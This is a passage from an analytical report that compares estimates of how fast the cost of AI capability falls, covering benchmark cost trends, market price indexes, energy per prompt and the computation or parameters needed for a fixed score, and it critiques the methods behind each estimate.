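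The final cost of $0.0004 almost certainly reflects a price cut. OpenAI introduced the GPT-5.6 models in early July 2026. Three weeks later it cut Luna's price by about 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). At the new price, $0.0004 pays for at most 333 output tokens, enough for a short line of reasoning. At the launch price of about $6 per million output tokens, it would pay for at most 67, and the question's input tokens would use up much of the $0.0004.

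At the launch price, the same answer would have cost about $0.002, a fall of about 145-fold since January 2025, or 32x a year. A single price cut on a model already on sale raised that rate to 80x. OpenAI credited more efficient serving systems, and Axios adds that cheap Chinese open-weight models had been putting pressure on the company's prices. Either could lower the price without the model doing less arithmetic per token.

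### Coding tests

Two coding benchmarks have published costs along with scores for long enough to show a trend. One of them, WeirdML, has 19 unusual machine-learning problems, and the model writes code for each and improves it over five rounds. In June 2023, getting GPT-4's score cost about $0.60 a task. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, later matched that score for about $0.0014 a task, a fall of more than 400-fold.

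The analysis behind the published rate uses every score threshold from 5% to 55% in five-point steps. It sets the cost of each threshold to 1 when a model first reaches it, then fits a single line to all the cost curves together. The cost halves every 2.37 months (about 33x a year) with ordinary least squares, every 1.99 months (about 65x) with a method that allows for errors in both cost and date, and every 1.67 months (about 146x) with a method that assumes all the error is in the dates.

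Aider Polyglot consists of 225 programming exercises in six languages. Its results cover only about a year and include few of the small models that could now reach the lower scores most cheaply. Its three fits range from 31x to 3,200x a year, a much wider spread than the other benchmark's, so they support little beyond the conclusion that costs fell fast. Ordinary least squares gives similar rates for the two benchmarks, 33x and 31x, but the other methods give very different rates for each.

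A halving every two months is a 64x drop per year, well above the 5x and 12x that Gundlach and colleagues found. Part of the difference comes from starting every curve on the day a model first reached the threshold. This gives a lot of weight to the steep early part of each decline, and most curves in a two-year data set are short.

The estimated rate of decline also depends on how the costs are dated. The testers ran the models in mid-2025 but dated each cost to the model's release. This makes little difference for proprietary models, but sellers of open-weight models often lower their prices after release. Meta released Llama 3.3 70B in December 2024, 18 months after the GPT-4 version in the comparison, which makes the decline about 57x a year. If the $0.0014 cost was only available in June 2025, the decline took two years and the rate was about 21x a year.

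The order of releases can also create an apparent drop in cost. OpenAI released o1-preview and the cheaper o1-mini on the same day, and o1-mini set the starting cost for the 35% threshold. If o1-preview had come out a day earlier, that curve would have begun with a huge one-day drop. The analysis samples costs once a month to reduce this effect, but cannot remove it.

### The cost of a correct answer

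Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, hold a correct answer fixed instead of a test score. Their measure is the expected cost of getting one:

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt ÷ probability that the attempt is correct

Suppose one model costs 1 cent per attempt and is right 20% of the time, while another costs 4 cents and is right 90% of the time. Their costs-of-pass are 5 cents and about 4.4 cents, so the more expensive model is slightly better value. If the weaker model cost half a cent per attempt, its cost-of-pass would be 2.5 cents and it would be the better value, but a score threshold of 75% would exclude it at any price. The comparison assumes that the buyer can recognize a correct answer for free, which is realistic for code with good tests but not for most legal or medical questions.

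Gundlach and colleagues quote results in which the cost-of-pass fell 24.5x a year on MATH-500 and 3.23x a year on the 2024 AIME questions. The first rate is over seven times the second, though both tests cover mathematics and the method is the same. This suggests that Roodman's range for mathematics, 16x to 19x, is narrow partly because of luck in the choice of tests. The AIME figure is also below the interval of 5.3x to 25.9x that Gundlach and colleagues give for their AIME-style tests, though the questions and periods differed.

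Erol and colleagues also examined where the savings came from. Small models lowered the cost of basic arithmetic problems, large models lowered the cost of questions that need a lot of knowledge, and reasoning models lowered the cost of hard mathematics. Techniques for getting better answers from an existing model helped much less. In majority voting, for instance, the model answers several times and the most common answer is used, but this usually improved accuracy too little to justify the extra attempts. Most of the decline therefore came from new models, which is consistent with record-low costs dropping in steps when developers release them.

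### Comparisons from late 2025 and 2026

More recent figures mostly compare two models. They are current, but a pair of models can produce almost any annual rate.

One of the most striking examples comes from ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. The news site Aigazine, citing the leaderboard, reports that OpenAI's o3-preview scored 75.7% at $200 a task, while GPT-5.1 later scored 72.8% at $0.67. Sam Altman called the 300-fold improvement in one year "nuts." But OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so the $200 is an estimate, not a price anyone paid. GPT-5.1 also scored about three points lower, so by the usual rule it had not reached the threshold.

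A small difference in score can mean a large difference in cost. On a coding index from Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80 at launch, the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra 77 and Luna 75. Terra cost about 60% less per task than Sol, and Luna about 80% less. Giving up five points therefore cut the cost per task about fivefold on the same day, without any technical progress. Someone who treats 75 as "roughly the same" as 80 can mistake this difference for a year's decline in cost.

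CatalystNeuro's post uses the broader Intelligence Index, an average of nine evaluations that gives the most weight to multi-step agent tasks. A level of capability that cost $1.22 per task in February 2026 cost $0.022 in August, a 56-fold fall in under six months. Over a full year, the post puts the fall for a given level at about 30-fold. The August prices date from three weeks after OpenAI cut Luna's price, so that one cut may account for much of the six-month fall. CatalystNeuro also had a model read about ten thousand papers to find out how often scientists reuse shared data sets. This cost a little over a hundred dollars in August and would have cost several thousand at March prices.

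OpenAI makes a more modest claim for Luna, that it performs about as well as the leading models of a year earlier at roughly 6% of the cost per task, which is about a 17-fold fall in cost in a year. The company chose the comparison to promote its own product, but the rate is close to Roodman's average.

### Why most of the estimates fall between 5x and 20x

| Source | What stays fixed | Annual factor |
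|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Score on GPQA Diamond | 5.3x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Score on AIME-style papers | 11.7x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Score on SWE-bench Verified | 4.7x |
| Roodman | Scores on five tests | 13x |
| Epoch AI | A given capability, rough trend | 5x to 10x |
| OpenAI | Performance of leading models a year earlier | 17x |
| Erol and colleagues | A correct answer on MATH-500 | 24.5x |
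| Erol and colleagues | A correct answer on AIME 2024 | 3.2x |
| WeirdML | Scores from 5% to 55% | 33x to 146x |

The studies in the middle of this range average over many scores and at least a year and a half of data. They combine the steep fall in cost that follows a new record score with the slower fall for capabilities that have been available for years. WeirdML, which starts every curve during the steep fall, gives a higher rate, as does the GPQA example in Roodman and Bye's summary.

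Counting tokens also narrows the range of estimates. When developers first turned to reasoning models, longer answers offset some of the savings from cheaper tokens. More recently, as on FrontierMath, shorter reasoning has lowered the cost even where tokens became more expensive. A study based on token prices alone would overstate the rate of decline in the first case and understate it in the second.

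The agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it looks because they share sources. Gundlach and colleagues used Epoch AI's token counts, and Roodman's study is Epoch AI's own work. CatalystNeuro took its costs from Artificial Analysis, which also supplied most of the prices for Gundlach and colleagues. An error in Epoch AI's or Artificial Analysis's records could therefore shift several of the estimates in the same direction. Changing only the regression moves the GPQA Diamond figure from 5x to 16x, nearly the full width of the range.

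Zhu's price index gives a much lower rate of decline. It covers every model in the data instead of only the cheapest, and measures the change in price per token at constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 2.4. The average list price rose slightly, so the whole decline came from more capable models entering at similar prices.

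This differs from the lowest cost of reaching a score, but the choice of models doesn't explain the whole gap. Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, and its price per token fell only 1.6x a year for the median capability of January 2025 and 2.3x for the top quarter. The period covered may explain some of the rest. The index did not fall between January and July 2026, and OpenAI's price cut for Luna came on 30 July, at the end of the data.

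Differences in token use could account for more of it, if newer models reach the same score with fewer tokens. Zhu tried to test this with a price per completed task, but could not tell from the results whether that price had risen or fallen, and withdrew an earlier claim of a decline. Artificial Analysis had counted each model's tokens only once, in July or August 2026, and the data included only 14 of the 87 models on Roodman's list of cheapest routes.

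## Prices and energy use in everyday service

When a better AI model comes out at the old price, many people who buy AI for their work switch to it and keep paying about the same per token. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) shows this with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models through one account. During 2025, the average price paid there stayed close to $1 per million input tokens and moved between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens, with no clear trend. But at a fixed level of capability, prices fell quickly: over roughly two years, the lowest price for a GPT-4-class model fell about 1,000-fold, or 32x a year.

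Both figures describe the same market, where the average stayed flat because developers moved to more capable models. In January 2025, the median token came from a model that scored 0.30 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, scaled here from 0 to 1. By December, it came from one that scored 0.44. GPT-4 scored 0.24 on the same scale.

### What buyers pay

Most buyers don't choose the models with record-low prices. Demirer and colleagues estimate that open-weight models cost about 87% less than closed models with the same benchmark score, yet in December 2025 open-weight models accounted for only about a quarter of the tokens on OpenRouter. They suggest that benchmarks may miss differences that matter to users, or that users may value open-weight models less for reasons such as brand, privacy and support. If the first explanation is right, record-low prices overstate the decline in the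 cost of a fixed level of capability.

Weighted by use, closed models changed price in only 0.9% of weeks, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models. New versions often cost the same as the ones they replace; Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, cost the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A developer who stays with one closed product line therefore benefits from progress mostly through better answers rather than lower bills.

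OpenRouter's customers are mostly young companies building apps, and programming makes up nearly half of recent use. Demirer and colleagues could not observe discounts for cached tokens, so the true average price was probably lower than the one they report.

More recent evidence comes from Ramp, which handles corporate spending for American businesses and so can see what they pay. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), the effective price peaked for the year at $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and had fallen 41% to $0.68 by early September, about six months later. At that pace, the price would fall by a factor of just under 3 in a full year, though measuring from a peak overstates the rate.

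Ramp attributes the fall partly to a series of price cuts. Besides the much larger cut to Luna, OpenAI lowered the price of its mid-range model, GPT-5.6 Terra, by 20%. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that the three largest developers all moved toward lower prices within weeks. Some businesses also made cheaper models the company-wide default. The most advanced models' share of tokens fell from a high of 53% in August to 45%. Such a shift can lower the average price considerably, because the effective rate in Ramp's data was $1.42 per million tokens for GPT-5.5 and $0.07 for GPT-5-nano.

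The average price seems to have risen before it fell. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that an index from the market-data company Silicon Data had doubled since late 2025. Fortune describes this as spending doubling, but the index appears to track the average price paid per token, which would fit with Ramp's peak in March. If buyers switched to more expensive models, the average could rise even while every fixed level of capability got cheaper.

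Backlist's *Enterprise token prices fell from about $10 to $2.50 per million* (2026) repeats a claim, attributed to Ramp's data, that prices fell fourfold in a single year. This figure should be treated with caution. The quotation dates from May 2026, two months after Ramp's own series peaked at $1.15, so the two can't be measuring the same thing. One series might include cached tokens and the other exclude them, but that is a guess.

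### Following a segment of the market

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) divides models into three tiers by price and market position and follows each tier over time. Economy models cost less than $0.50 per million input tokens, mid-tier models $0.50 to $5, and flagships more than $5. The paper reports how fast prices fall as a half-life, or halving time.

| Tier | Price records | Half-life | Annual factor | R² |
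|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 23 | 1.10 years | 1.9x | 0.19 |
| Mid | 25 | 1.55 years | 1.6x | 0.31 |
| Flagship | 12 | 3.59 years | 1.2x | 0.03 |

R² is the share of the variation in logged prices that the date accounts for. It is under a third even in the mid tier, so these trends are loose, and flagship prices show almost no trend. The half-lives come from 60 prices that Du compiled by hand. His data set also includes 318 models from OpenRouter, but he collected those prices on a single day in March 2026, so they can't show a trend.

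These rates are far below the 5x to 13x a year that most studies find for the cost of completing a test, mainly because tiers group models by market position, and the models in each tier get better over time. Developers usually price a new mid-range model like other mid-range models, however much better it is. The largest savings come from switching to a cheaper tier, and a trend fitted within one tier misses them. For example, no single tier covers the full drop in price from GPT-4 to Phi 4.

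The price bands would also limit the measured decline if Du applied them strictly, since a price that must stay between $0.50 and $5 can fall at most tenfold. He seems to have applied them loosely, because his representative mid-tier sequence starts with GPT-4 at $30 in March 2023 and ends with GPT-4.1 at $2 in April 2025. Prices in that sequence fell 3.7x a year, well above the 1.6x for the whole tier, because the tier's line is also fitted to other companies' prices.

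Du's figure of a 600-fold price decline comes from comparing GPT-3, at $60 in June 2020, with Gemini 2.0 Flash, at $0.10 in February 2025. Over those 56 months, that is a decline of about 3.9x a year. The comparison holds neither the score nor the tier fixed, and Gemini 2.0 Flash is a far better model than GPT-3.

Du also tests for a break in the trend and finds the strongest one in May 2024, with a p-value of 0.005. He interprets it as the point when competition replaced technology as the main cause of falling prices. The timing is plausible, because GPT-4o and DeepSeek's very cheap V2 both came out that month. But Du tried every possible date and picked the one with the strongest result. An ordinary p-value doesn't account for that search, so 0.005 overstates the evidence for a break.

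Du attributes −0.9% of the cost reduction to graphics chips and 103.7% to a productivity residual, and concludes that better software and model design drove the decline. But the residual covers everything the measured inputs fail to explain. That would include shrinking profit margins, and Du himself argues that competition was pushing prices down.

### Price indexes that adjust for quality

Statistical agencies have long had the same problem with computers, which improve every year while their prices barely change. The simplest remedy is a matched-model index, which compares each product's price with its price a month earlier and averages the changes. For AI, this index misses nearly all of the fall in the price of a given capability. Zhu finds that matched prices fell by only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, because developers seldom change a model's price and the index excludes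 a new model until its second month on sale.

A hedonic index, such as Zhu's main one, uses a regression instead:

log(price) = constant + β × capability + month effect

The coefficient β is the extra price that goes with extra capability, and the month effects track how the price of a given capability changes. Zhu uses them to estimate the rate of about 1.7x a year described above. The decline came in jumps, with half of it in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano first appeared in the data. In those months, models already on sale moved the index by at most 0.2%.

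The size of the decline depends heavily on the capability scale. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones showed signs that developers had trained on the questions. When Zhu removed those six, the ranking of models barely changed (a correlation of 0.998), but the distances between models did. In the version that treats each capability estimate as exact, β roughly halved and the annual factor of decline dropped from 2.4x to 1.5x. Across all of Zhu's treatments of the scale and its errors, the factor ranges from 1.4x to 2.4x.

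An unweighted index also gives a model that nobody uses as much influence as the market leader. Zhu calculated price declines with and without usage weights for 56 models with usage records from 2025. Quality-adjusted prices fell 7x a year when every listing counted equally and 21x when each model counted in proportion to its tokens. The sample is small and comes from one marketplace, the estimates have wide intervals, and even the unweighted rate is far above that of the full index. Still, the results suggest that the price of capability fell fastest among the models developers used most, and that 1.7x may be too low for a typical buyer.

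The OECD has produced the other main index. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) introduced its method. For language models, the OECD measures quality as a weighted sum of scores for undergraduate-level questions, graduate-level questions, novel problems and users' preferences. The 2025 index, which also covers models for images and sound, fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or 2.4x a year. In a later brief, the OECD puts the fall for language models alone at nearly 80% over the 27 months from January 2024 to April 2026, or about 2x a year.

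Both indexes therefore show prices falling by roughly 2x a year, and they share the weakness of relying on prices from Artificial Analysis. Their results differ from those of studies that track record-low prices partly because the indexes average over the whole market. Demirer and colleagues found that models with the same score can differ in price by up to a factor of 100.

None of these price series accounts for the length of an answer, and the OECD warns that agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, use far more tokens per task.

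### Energy per prompt at Google

Energy use is a useful check on prices because it doesn't include a profit margin. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang et al., 2025) reports that the median text prompt in Google's Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, 33 times less than a year earlier, which implies about 8 watt-hours in May 2024.

Google measured power in its data centers while the machines were serving real users. Of the 0.24 watt-hours, the AI chips used 0.14, the host machines' processors and memory 0.06, idle machines kept in reserve 0.02, and cooling and other overheads 0.02. Counting only the AI chips in Google's most efficient data centers would have given 0.10 watt-hours.

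Estimates of energy use depend heavily on what a study counts. Elsworth and colleagues cite two measurements of the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, that differ sixfold. They also cite outside estimates of 3 watt-hours for a GPT-3.5 prompt, made in 2023, and 0.3 watt-hours for a GPT-4o prompt, made in 2025. These two estimates rest on different assumptions, so they are not reliable evidence of a tenfold improvement. Google's comparison is much better evidence of a real change because it applies one method at both dates.

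Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to improvements in the models and 1.4 to keeping the machines busier. Together these already give a factor of 32, so newer chips seem to have contributed little that year unless their effect is included in the factor of 23. The model improvements include mixture-of-experts designs, arithmetic with fewer bits per number, and small models trained to imitate larger ones. Only some of these reduce the number of operations, which is what matters under a FLOP/s cap.

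Elsworth and colleagues calculated the median from each model's average energy per prompt, not from measurements of individual prompts. They ranked the models in the app by that average, found which model served the prompt in the middle of the ranking, and reported that model's average. This median can jump when traffic moves from one model to another, even if neither model becomes more efficient. Suppose a large model uses 8 watt-hours per prompt and a small one 0.24, and the small model's share of prompts rises from 45% to 55%. The median falls 33-fold, from 8 to 0.24 watt-hours, while the mean falls only from 4.5 to 3.7.

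The paper doesn't show that Google's figure came about this way. But Elsworth and colleagues don't report the mean or the different models' shares, so a reader can't tell how much of the 33x reflects a change in which model answers the typical prompt. They chose the median because a few prompts with very long answers, or on little-used models, would distort the mean. This makes sense for describing a typical user, but a measure of total energy use has to account for those energy-intensive prompts.

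Capability was not fixed either. Users may have asked for different things in 2025 than in 2024, and the paper doesn't report how the quality or length of the answers changed. The 33x figure understates the gain at fixed quality if the answers improved, and overstates it if Google routed ordinary questions to a weaker model. The result is good evidence that the physical resources used for a typical prompt can fall very fast in real service. But it covers only one year at one company, and it isn't directly comparable to the 13x a year for test scores because the two figures measure different things.

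### Intelligence per watt

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) studied models small enough to run on a personal computer or workstation. They gave the models about a million questions, half of them real chat messages. An answer to a chat message counted as successful if another AI model judged it at least as good as a much larger model's answer. They then divided the share of questions each model answered successfully by the power the chip drew, in watts. The last column below follows from the other two figures in each row.

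| Year | Model and chip | Success rate | Success rate per watt | Implied power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B on Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B on Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 | 271 W |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B on Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 | 171 W |

The ratio improved 5.3-fold in two years, or 2.3x a year. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a 3.1x gain over that period to the models (about 1.8x a year) and a 1.7x gain to the hardware (about 1.3x a year).

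In the table, the success rate rose from 23.2% to 71.3%, a factor of 3.1, and the power fell from 293 to 171 watts, a factor of 1.7. The model's 3.1x is therefore a gain in accuracy. It does not mean that a model in 2025 needed a third of the computation to do what a model did in 2023. Because the success rate cannot exceed 100%, it can rise from 71.3% by a factor of only 1.4.

The same study contains a better clue about fixed capability. In 2025, Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, answered about half the questions correctly, more than twice the share Mixtral did. Mixtral uses about 12.9 billion parameters for each token, so the computation per token fell to a third or less. The newer model may have written longer answers, however, which would cancel some of the saving.

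The improvement is 18-fold when measured by energy instead of power, because energy also depends on how long an answer takes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to the models and 5.9 to the hardware. The annual rate is 4.2x if the gain took two years, but 8.7x if it took 16 months, the period given in their chart's caption. The split between models and hardware is also doubtful. Dividing 18 by the gain in accuracy gives almost exactly 5.9, and if they calculated the hardware's share that way, a model that answers faster because it does less arithmetic would count as better hardware.

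All the measurements in the two-year comparison come from chips handling one question at a time. This is realistic for a laptop but not for a data center, where processing 64 questions together produced 11 to 20 times as many correct answers per unit of energy.

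## Computation and model size needed for a fixed score

The price of an answer can fall because chips get cheaper, because sellers accept thinner margins, or because a model needs less computation to reach the same answer. Over a year the effects multiply:

fall in cost per task = fall in hardware cost per FLOP × fall in markup × fall in FLOP per task

Of the three factors, only the reduction in computation needed for a fixed score makes a FLOP/s cap less restrictive. It is hard to measure because the companies behind the leading closed models don't publish their sizes. Researchers can estimate it by dividing the other two factors out of prices, or by counting parameters in open-weight models, whose sizes are public. The first method gives a reduction of about 3x a year and the second about 11x. Most of this section is about why they differ.

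### Dividing out the hardware

Gundlach and colleagues took the first route. They started from the best-value open-weight models, for which the cost of a fixed score fell 4.6x a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7x on AIME, and assumed that competition keeps the markup on these models small. That leaves hardware. They cite Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (2024) and read it as costs falling 30% a year. A cost that falls 30% leaves 0.7 of itself, so they multiplied by 0.7, which is the same as dividing by 1.43:

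4.60 × 0.7 = 3.2 (GPQA Diamond)

4.68 × 0.7 = 3.3 (AIME)

This is where the widely quoted figure of 3x a year comes from, but it probably rests on a misreading of the hardware trend. Rahman's title refers to performance per dollar, and Epoch AI, which published his work, describes the same trend as chips becoming "30% more cost-effective" each year. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation as it did a year ago, a fixed amount of computation costs 1/1.3, or 77%, of what it did. The right divisor is therefore 1.3, which corresponds to a 23% fall in cost.

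Epoch AI more recently estimated that performance per dollar rose 49% a year for chips bought from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Most of the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied, April 2024 to November 2025, came after this speedup.

| Hardware assumption | Divisor | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
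|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar rises 30% a year | 1.30 | 3.5x | 3.6x |
| Cost falls 30% a year | 1.43 | 3.2x | 3.3x |
| Performance per dollar rises 49% a year | 1.49 | 3.1x | 3.1x |
| Performance per dollar doubles each year | 2.00 | 2.3x | 2.3x |

The correction in the last row is probably too large. Epoch AI's figures cover the chips companies bought each quarter, but a seller in 2025 was also using chips from 2023 and 2024, so the hardware in use improved more slowly.

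These choices all matter less than either the statistical error or the selection of models. With a divisor of 1.3, the 90% interval for GPQA Diamond runs from 1.7x to 7.4x. If the sample includes every open-weight model instead of only the best-value ones, the same division gives 0.9x for GPQA Diamond, which means no progress, and 2.0x for AIME.

Gundlach and colleagues point out that their threefold yearly fall in computation resembles the 3.1x gain from better models in *Intelligence per Watt*. But the 3.1x gain was in accuracy and took two years, so it doesn't confirm their estimate.

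### Whether open-weight prices follow costs

The division works only if competition between sellers kept the markup about the same. In a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues explained that they used the lowest available price partly because developers often charge much more for their own open-weight models than other sellers do.

A commenter on the post doubted that the lowest price equals the cost of serving the model. Hans Gundlach agreed that many sellers still optimize for fast replies, which cost more because each chip serves fewer users at once. If sellers gradually moved to slower, cheaper service, the price would fall even if the models did not improve. Gundlach hoped that choosing the cheapest seller each time would keep the comparison consistent, but knew of no data to test this.

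A more common objection is that sellers lose money on inference and cover the loss with investors' money. Selling below cost doesn't by itself bias the annual rate, because if a seller always charges half of cost, its prices fall exactly as fast as its costs. The rate is too high only if the discount has grown relative to cost. Suppose sellers broke even in April 2024 and charged half of cost by November 2025. The discount would account for a twofold fall in price over 19 months, or 1.55x a year. The 4.6x annual fall in price would then be a 3.0x annual fall in cost, and dividing by 1.3 for hardware would leave 2.3x.

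Loss-making offers could bias the results for two reasons. First, the lowest price on a list is more likely than the average one to be loss-making. Gundlach and colleagues removed offers with a price of zero but kept those priced just above zero. Second, they removed price rises, so if a cheap seller dropped a model because it was losing money, the unsustainable price stays in the data but the rise that followed does not. The size of the effect can't be determined without sellers' accounts.

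The cheapest seller may also be offering a slightly different version of the model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites a test of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models, in which 11 services gave answers that differed statistically from those of the model Meta published. If some sellers cut costs by running a degraded version, pairing their price with the original model's score understates the cost of that score.

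Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure the effect of competition by comparing how fast prices fell for closed models and for open-weight ones. Their rate for all best-value models, used here as a stand-in for closed models, is 1.2 times the open-weight rate on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 times on AIME. Sellers charge the same price per token for physics and mathematics questions, so shrinking margins should affect both tests about equally. Much of the gap on AIME must therefore have another cause, such as closed models improving faster at mathematics.

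Open-weight models have also trailed the best closed ones by four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). This is a minor problem, because a steady lag moves the trend later without changing its slope. A chip shortage could be a bigger problem, as Epoch AI expects that demand for inference may soon exceed supply and raise the price of the most capable models. Prices would then understate progress, because they could rise while the computation per task kept falling.

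### Savings that don't reduce the arithmetic

Removing the effects of hardware and margins from the fall in price leaves everything else that makes an answer cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues define this remainder as the reduction in the operations needed for a task, but their method can't isolate that reduction. In the LessWrong post, they acknowledged that some of the innovations they counted, such as lower-precision numbers and better scheduling, do not strictly save FLOP.

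If a seller stores a model's parameters in 8 bits each instead of 16, the chip reads half as much data from memory and can often do twice as many operations a second, but the number of operations stays the same. Scheduling software that groups more users together has a similar effect. In speculative sampling, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. This adds operations, since the large model also processes drafts it rejects, but it saves money because the chip reads the large model's parameters less often.

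These savings could be a large part of the 3x. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of November 2026, the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6x in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6x, so each unit of computing capacity supported about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year before. Part of that gain comes from newer chips and better serving software, and a hardware adjustment based on peak operations per second would miss it. If something similar happened in the years that Gundlach and colleagues studied, removing it would cut their 3.5x to about 2x. The years and workloads differ, so this is only a rough estimate.

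The 3x residual is thus more likely to overstate than understate the fall in FLOP per task for the models it covers. Counting parameters avoids all of these problems but has others.

### The densing law

The best-known count of parameters is by Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*. They define a model's capability density as

density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

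where the effective parameters are the number that a standard reference model would need to get the same test scores. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

To find the effective number, they trained six small models, with 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters, on varying amounts of text. They then fitted the usual formula for a model's loss, which here measures how unlikely the model finds a correct worked answer:

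loss = a × N^−α + b × D^−β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A second, S-shaped curve, fitted to larger models from the MiniCPM-3 family, converts loss into a test score. Working backwards through both curves gives the number of parameters the reference model would need to reach any given score, assuming it trains on 1 trillion tokens.

Xiao and colleagues measured the density of 29 open-weight models released since February 2023, using MMLU, a set of hard reasoning problems, a mathematics test and two programming tests. Meta's first Llama models had densities below 0.1. By 2024, Google's Gemma-2-9B and the Chinese model MiniCPM-3-4B had reached about 3. A line fitted to the natural logarithm of the highest densities to date rises by 0.0073 a day, so density doubles every 95 days and the number of parameters needed for a given score falls by a factor of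 e^(0.0073 × 365), or about 14, each year.

The paper's headline figure is a doubling every 3.3 months, or about 12x a year. A later version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, covers 51 models up to April 2025. Its doubling time is 3.5 months, or 11x a year, according to *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University. Most models in the original study are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token, so FLOP per token fell at about the same rate as parameter count.

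The trend was slower before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Using MMLU alone, Xiao and colleagues found a slope of 0.0048 a day for that period, or 5.8x a year. This partly explains why FLOP per token fell only 3.9x a year between GPT-3 and Llama 3.2 3B, a comparison that starts in 2021.

The lowest price for matching GPT-3.5 halved every 2.6 months, a drop of about 25x a year. If parameters fell 14x a year, smaller models would account for most of that drop, and cheaper hardware, better serving and thinner margins together would account for the remaining 1.8x.

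#### How far to trust it

Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the rise in density to more and better training data. Meta trained the first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. A model trained on fifteen times as much text as the reference model will be denser even if its developer has discovered nothing new. This makes no difference for a FLOP/s cap, since the model needs less computation per token either way. But it does affect how long the trend can last, because extra data shrinks only the second term in the loss formula. The first term depends on size alone, so a small model reaches a floor that more text of the same kind can't lower.

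The backward calculation also magnifies errors. Effective size varies with the size-dependent part of the loss raised to the power −1/α. Lowering that part by 10% would raise effective size by 42% if α were 0.3, and would nearly triple it if α were 0.1. A developer who trained on questions like those in the tests would raise the model's score modestly and its density much more. Partly to avoid this, Xiao and colleagues tested only base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. They concede that many developers now mix such material into the main training run, and that some scores are inflated.

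The team also has a stake in the result because it develops the MiniCPM models. One of these is among the densest in the study, and the team trained its reference models on that model's training text. In one of its examples, MiniCPM-1-2.4B matched Mistral-7B four months later with about 35% of the parameters. The comparison would be more convincing if someone outside the team had chosen the pair.

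Like the lists of record-low prices, the fit uses only the best model at each date. Shrinking an existing model was often not enough to reach the fitted line. When Xiao and colleagues compared smaller models with the larger models these were derived from, only Gemma-2-9B had a higher density than the original.

### Knowledge takes up space

Li directly challenges the densing law. He wrote 1,400 questions about facts that a model can't work out, such as the year in which an obscure university opened or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Estimates of how much a model can store range from 2 to about 3.6 bits per parameter. Picking one year out of the last five centuries takes about 9 bits, so storing each founding date takes roughly three to five parameters, no matter how good the training is.

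Li then tested whether newer models answer more factual questions correctly than older models of the same size. Across 100 open-weight models, the share of correct answers at a fixed size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33), while the densing law predicts 1.29 points. To convert this to model size, assume the law's prediction means that the parameters needed for a given level of factual recall halve every 3.5 months. Li's estimate then implies that they fell by a factor of about 1.3 a year, and the top of the interval implies a factor of about 1.8.

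Other parts of Li's paper have drawn heavy criticism. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the code for an earlier version and found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that an undocumented scoring choice greatly inflated the estimated sizes of closed models. But the result about time held in every check they made, including comparisons limited to models from the same developer or family.

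They don't accept that it refutes the densing law. At a fixed size, scores on tests such as MMLU and HumanEval have improved, often dramatically, and Xiao and colleagues never claimed to cover rare facts. They also call the densing law paper "very suspect" for other reasons, but they leave those for a possible later post, so that remark carries little weight. Reasoning and coding seem to have needed fewer and fewer parameters, while memorizing facts has not. Any test that mixes the two will show a rate in between.

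Storing more facts can take more parameters without taking more FLOP per token. Li found that in mixture-of-experts models, factual recall follows the total number of parameters more closely than the number active for each token. A developer can therefore store many facts in experts that are inactive for most tokens, so the arithmetic per token can fall even when the total size can't. Storing those experts takes memory, which a FLOP/s cap doesn't limit.

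### Active parameters

Density based on total parameters is therefore the wrong measure of computation for mixture-of-experts models. In their LessWrong post, Gundlach and colleagues instead plotted the lowest number of active parameters among models in each band of scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They consider this a better measure of progress in FLOP than prices. The number fell over time, but the trend differed greatly between high-scoring and low-scoring models, so no single rate describes the decline.

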